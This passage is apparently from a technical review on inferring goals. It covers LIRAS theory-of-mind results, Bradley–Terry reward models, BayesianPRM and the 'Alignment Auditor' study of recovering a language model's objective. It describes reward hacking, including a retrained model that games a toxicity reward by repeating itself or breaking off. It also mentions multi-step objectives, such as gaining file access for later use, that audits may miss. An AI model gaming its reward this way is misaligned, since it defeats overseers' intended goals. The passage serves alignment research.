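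The researchers measured how closely the results correlated with human ratings, since no single answer is correct when the evidence is ambiguous. The puzzles involved a student choosing between food trucks, an astronaut crossing different terrains, and players who need keys to reach gems. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively small model.

| Correlation with human ratings | Gemini alone | o3 alone | LIRAS |
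|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut, rewards | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut, costs | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Keys, one door each | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Keys, reusable | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Keys, two per door | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Keys, different colour from door | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Keys, two players | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

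In one puzzle, the player walks towards a blue key. When each key could open only one door, people thought the player wanted gem B, because closer keys would have been better for the other gems. When keys were reusable, the blue key could also open both doors on the way to gem A, and people rated A and B about equally likely. LIRAS changed its ratings in the same way. The o3 model did the opposite, rating A and B similarly when each key worked once and favouring B when keys were reusable.

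Ying and colleagues also gave Gemini the completed description of the environment and agent and asked it to estimate the answers itself. Its estimates' correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, so LIRAS's success depended on the Bayesian program. However, the method has a narrow scope because it reads images one grid square at a time, needs an explicit list of possible actions, and can't yet handle competition between agents well.

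These comparisons all used language models from 2025 or earlier. In Ying and colleagues' tests, o3 was already slightly ahead of LIRAS on three of the nine measures, and newer models may have narrowed the gap further. Hybrids would still have an advantage if the gap closed, because an observer can inspect their proposed goals and likelihoods and correct the ones that look wrong.

### Reward models

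A reward model learns from human judgements to score a system's outputs. In the usual setup, people see two outputs and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of their choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score that the network gives each output. This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1. Engineers usually fit the network by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to minimise

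loss = −Σ log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. Only differences in scores matter, so comparisons between answers to the same question don't reveal whether the answers to one question are better than the answers to another.

A single network fitted this way doesn't show how much evidence supports its scores. If three out of four people prefer A to B, the best-fitting score difference is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. The best fit is the same if 300 out of 400 people prefer A. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over this chance would report a 95% credible interval from 28% to 95% for the small sample and from 71% to 79% for the large one. If all four people in the small sample prefer A, there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because a larger difference always fits better.

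Hidden uncertainty in a reward model does the most damage when another program searches for outputs with high scores. Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will then be about 1.8 too high on average. A program that trains a language model to maximise the score searches much more thoroughly, and may find outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

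### Ensembles and approximate posteriors

A common remedy is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The ensemble can serve as a rough posterior if each member represents one possible reward function and has a weight. But members trained on the same data can share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

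*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to score individual steps of reasoning. A process reward model estimates the probability that a language model will correctly complete a partial solution. Its training data record how many of 16 attempts to complete each partial solution succeeded.

Qiao and colleagues separate the error in this estimate into two parts:

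r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here r is the estimate, q₁ is the true success rate of the language model that produced the training data, and q₂ is that of the model now solving the problem. Suppose r = 0.70, q₁ = 0.75 and q₂ = 0.40. The estimate is 0.05 too low for the original model but 0.30 too high for the weaker one. More training data from the original model would not fix the overestimate for the weaker model.

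Their system, BayesianPRM, attaches 20 small scoring networks to one shared language model, InternVL3-8B. Each scoring network contains a fixed random component that helps keep the 20 from becoming identical. Another network learns how much weight to give each score for a particular unfinished solution. Its training pushes the weights towards

weight ∝ [r^K × (1 − r)^(16 − K)]^(1/0.05)

where K is the number of successful attempts and r is one network's score. The expression in square brackets is proportional to the likelihood of K successes. With the exponent set to 1, this would be Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the 20 networks.

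The actual exponent is 1/0.05 = 20, so the system treats 16 attempts as if they were 320. This is the reverse of the tempering that makes an observer learn more slowly. For example, 10 successes in 16 attempts favour a score of 0.7 over 0.5 by a factor of only 1.35, but raising this to the 20th power gives a factor of about 400.

BayesianPRM then multiplies each weight by exp(−r/0.05) to counter overestimates. In the same example, this favours 0.5 over 0.7 by a factor of about 55, which reduces 0.7's lead to about 7 to 1. Qiao and colleagues interpret this step as another Bayesian update with exp(−r/0.05) as the likelihood. But the factor depends only on the score and uses no new observation, so it is better understood as a deliberately cautious adjustment. The system returns the weighted average of the 20 scores.

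They tested it on four benchmarks that require reasoning about images, three of them mathematical. To measure calibration, they had InternVL3-8B finish each partial solution 16 times and compared its success rate with the predicted rate. They also had InternVL3-8B write 16 complete answers to each question and used the reward model to choose among them.

| Average over four benchmarks | Ordinary process reward model | BayesianPRM |
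|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.257 | 0.186 |
| Mean squared error | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| Mean squared error from overestimates only | 0.195 | 0.148 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answers | 55.0% | 56.5% |

Calibration clearly improved, but when similar predictions were grouped, predicted success rates still differed from actual rates by an average of about 19 percentage points. Accuracy improved only slightly. A majority vote among the 16 answers, without a reward model, scored 54.3%, and results on individual benchmarks typically varied by about half a point to a point between training runs. Removing either adjustment lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points on every benchmark.

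BayesianPRM roughly approximates a posterior. It replaces an infinite range of reward functions with 20, all of which share one language model, and it has to estimate their weights for new problems, where no successes have been counted yet. Researchers can, however, check its estimates by running more attempts. With a reward model trained on human preferences, they can check how well it predicts new choices, but those choices may differ from what people want.

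### Language models as the agents

A language model's account of its own goals, like a person's, is behaviour that must itself be interpreted. When Ying and colleagues asked o3 to justify its ratings of other agents' mental states, its explanations contained factual mistakes and illogical statements even where the ratings resembled people's, so a plausible rating doesn't guarantee a reliable explanation.

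In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a language model's objective from its outputs in a setting where they already knew the objective. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using rewards from a toxicity classifier. For each prompt, they paired an output from the trained model with one from the original model, then tried to recover the reward from these pairs.

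They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal states:

R(output) = θ · φ(output)

The list φ contains the features, and θ contains a weight for each. The prior for every weight is a Gaussian centred on zero. Bou and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula for the likelihood and treat the trained model's output as the preferred output. They approximate the posterior with a separate Gaussian for each weight. They add the data in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

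Neither model ever chose between the two outputs, so the Bradley–Terry formula may seem out of place. It does have a justification here, because the training maximised the reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. If the reference is the original model and the training fully succeeds, the result is

P_trained(output) ∝ P_original(output) × exp(R(output)/λ)

Suppose an observer sees one output from each model and has to say which came from the trained one. The probabilities under the original model cancel, and the Bradley–Terry formula with scores R/λ gives the probability that each output came from the trained model. The likelihood therefore suits a model trained in this way from a known starting point, but it would be a much stronger assumption for a model with an unknown history.

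### Testing the inferred objective

Bou and colleagues split the uncertainty about which output is preferred into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty under each reward function + disagreement between reward functions

Suppose the overall probability is 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. If every plausible reward function gives 50%, they agree that the outputs are equally good. If half of the reward functions give 99% and half give 1%, disagreement accounts for about 0.92 bits of the uncertainty. Only disagreement reflects the observer's uncertainty about the objective, which more data could reduce.

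In the main test, the inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text fairly well. The average rewards for the two kinds of text differed by 1.3 standard deviations for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.8 for an eight-billion-parameter one. The method also worked to some extent when the objective was helpfulness. It identified the preferred output in about 73% of pairs, and its accuracy was barely higher for the larger model.

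Bou and colleagues found that inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts raised uncertainty about the resulting outputs, as they had hoped. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of an output's inferred reward and its distance from the training data. This correlation is weaker evidence that the inferred objective is right than it appears, because when the reward is a weighted sum with uncertain weights, its variance grows as the features move away from their average. The correlation could be almost as high if the inferred objective were wrong.

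The posterior also narrowed over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues interpret as evidence that the objective was becoming easier to identify. But more data normally narrows a posterior even when the model is wrong, as it did for the observer who didn't know about the ice. Treating the weights as independent can also hide uncertainty, because it ignores combinations of weights that could change together without affecting the predictions.

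A narrower posterior needs careful interpretation. In one comparison, the logarithm of the product of all the weights' variances was −196 with a single round and −897 with sequential rounds, while accuracy was similar. If the billion-parameter Llama has one weight for each of its 2,048 internal features, the typical variance was only about 29% lower with sequential rounds. Exact Bayesian inference would give the same final posterior however the data were divided into rounds, so if both versions used the same pairs, the difference must come from the approximation.

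The most convincing test was to retrain the original model with the inferred reward. With the average reward function from any of rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The reward function from the first round led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, changing the subject or breaking off abruptly, and its final toxicity was worse. Retraining can expose errors that would go unnoticed when the reward fits the original pairs well, because it pushes the model toward outputs that exploit the reward.

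The test also required the true reward for comparison, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have. The toxicity objective was simple, and the models only had to continue a text by about 20 tokens, or word fragments. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is restrictive for more complex behaviour. Their method also treats every output as a single action, so it can't recognise an objective that a model pursues over several steps, such as gaining access to a file now to use it later.
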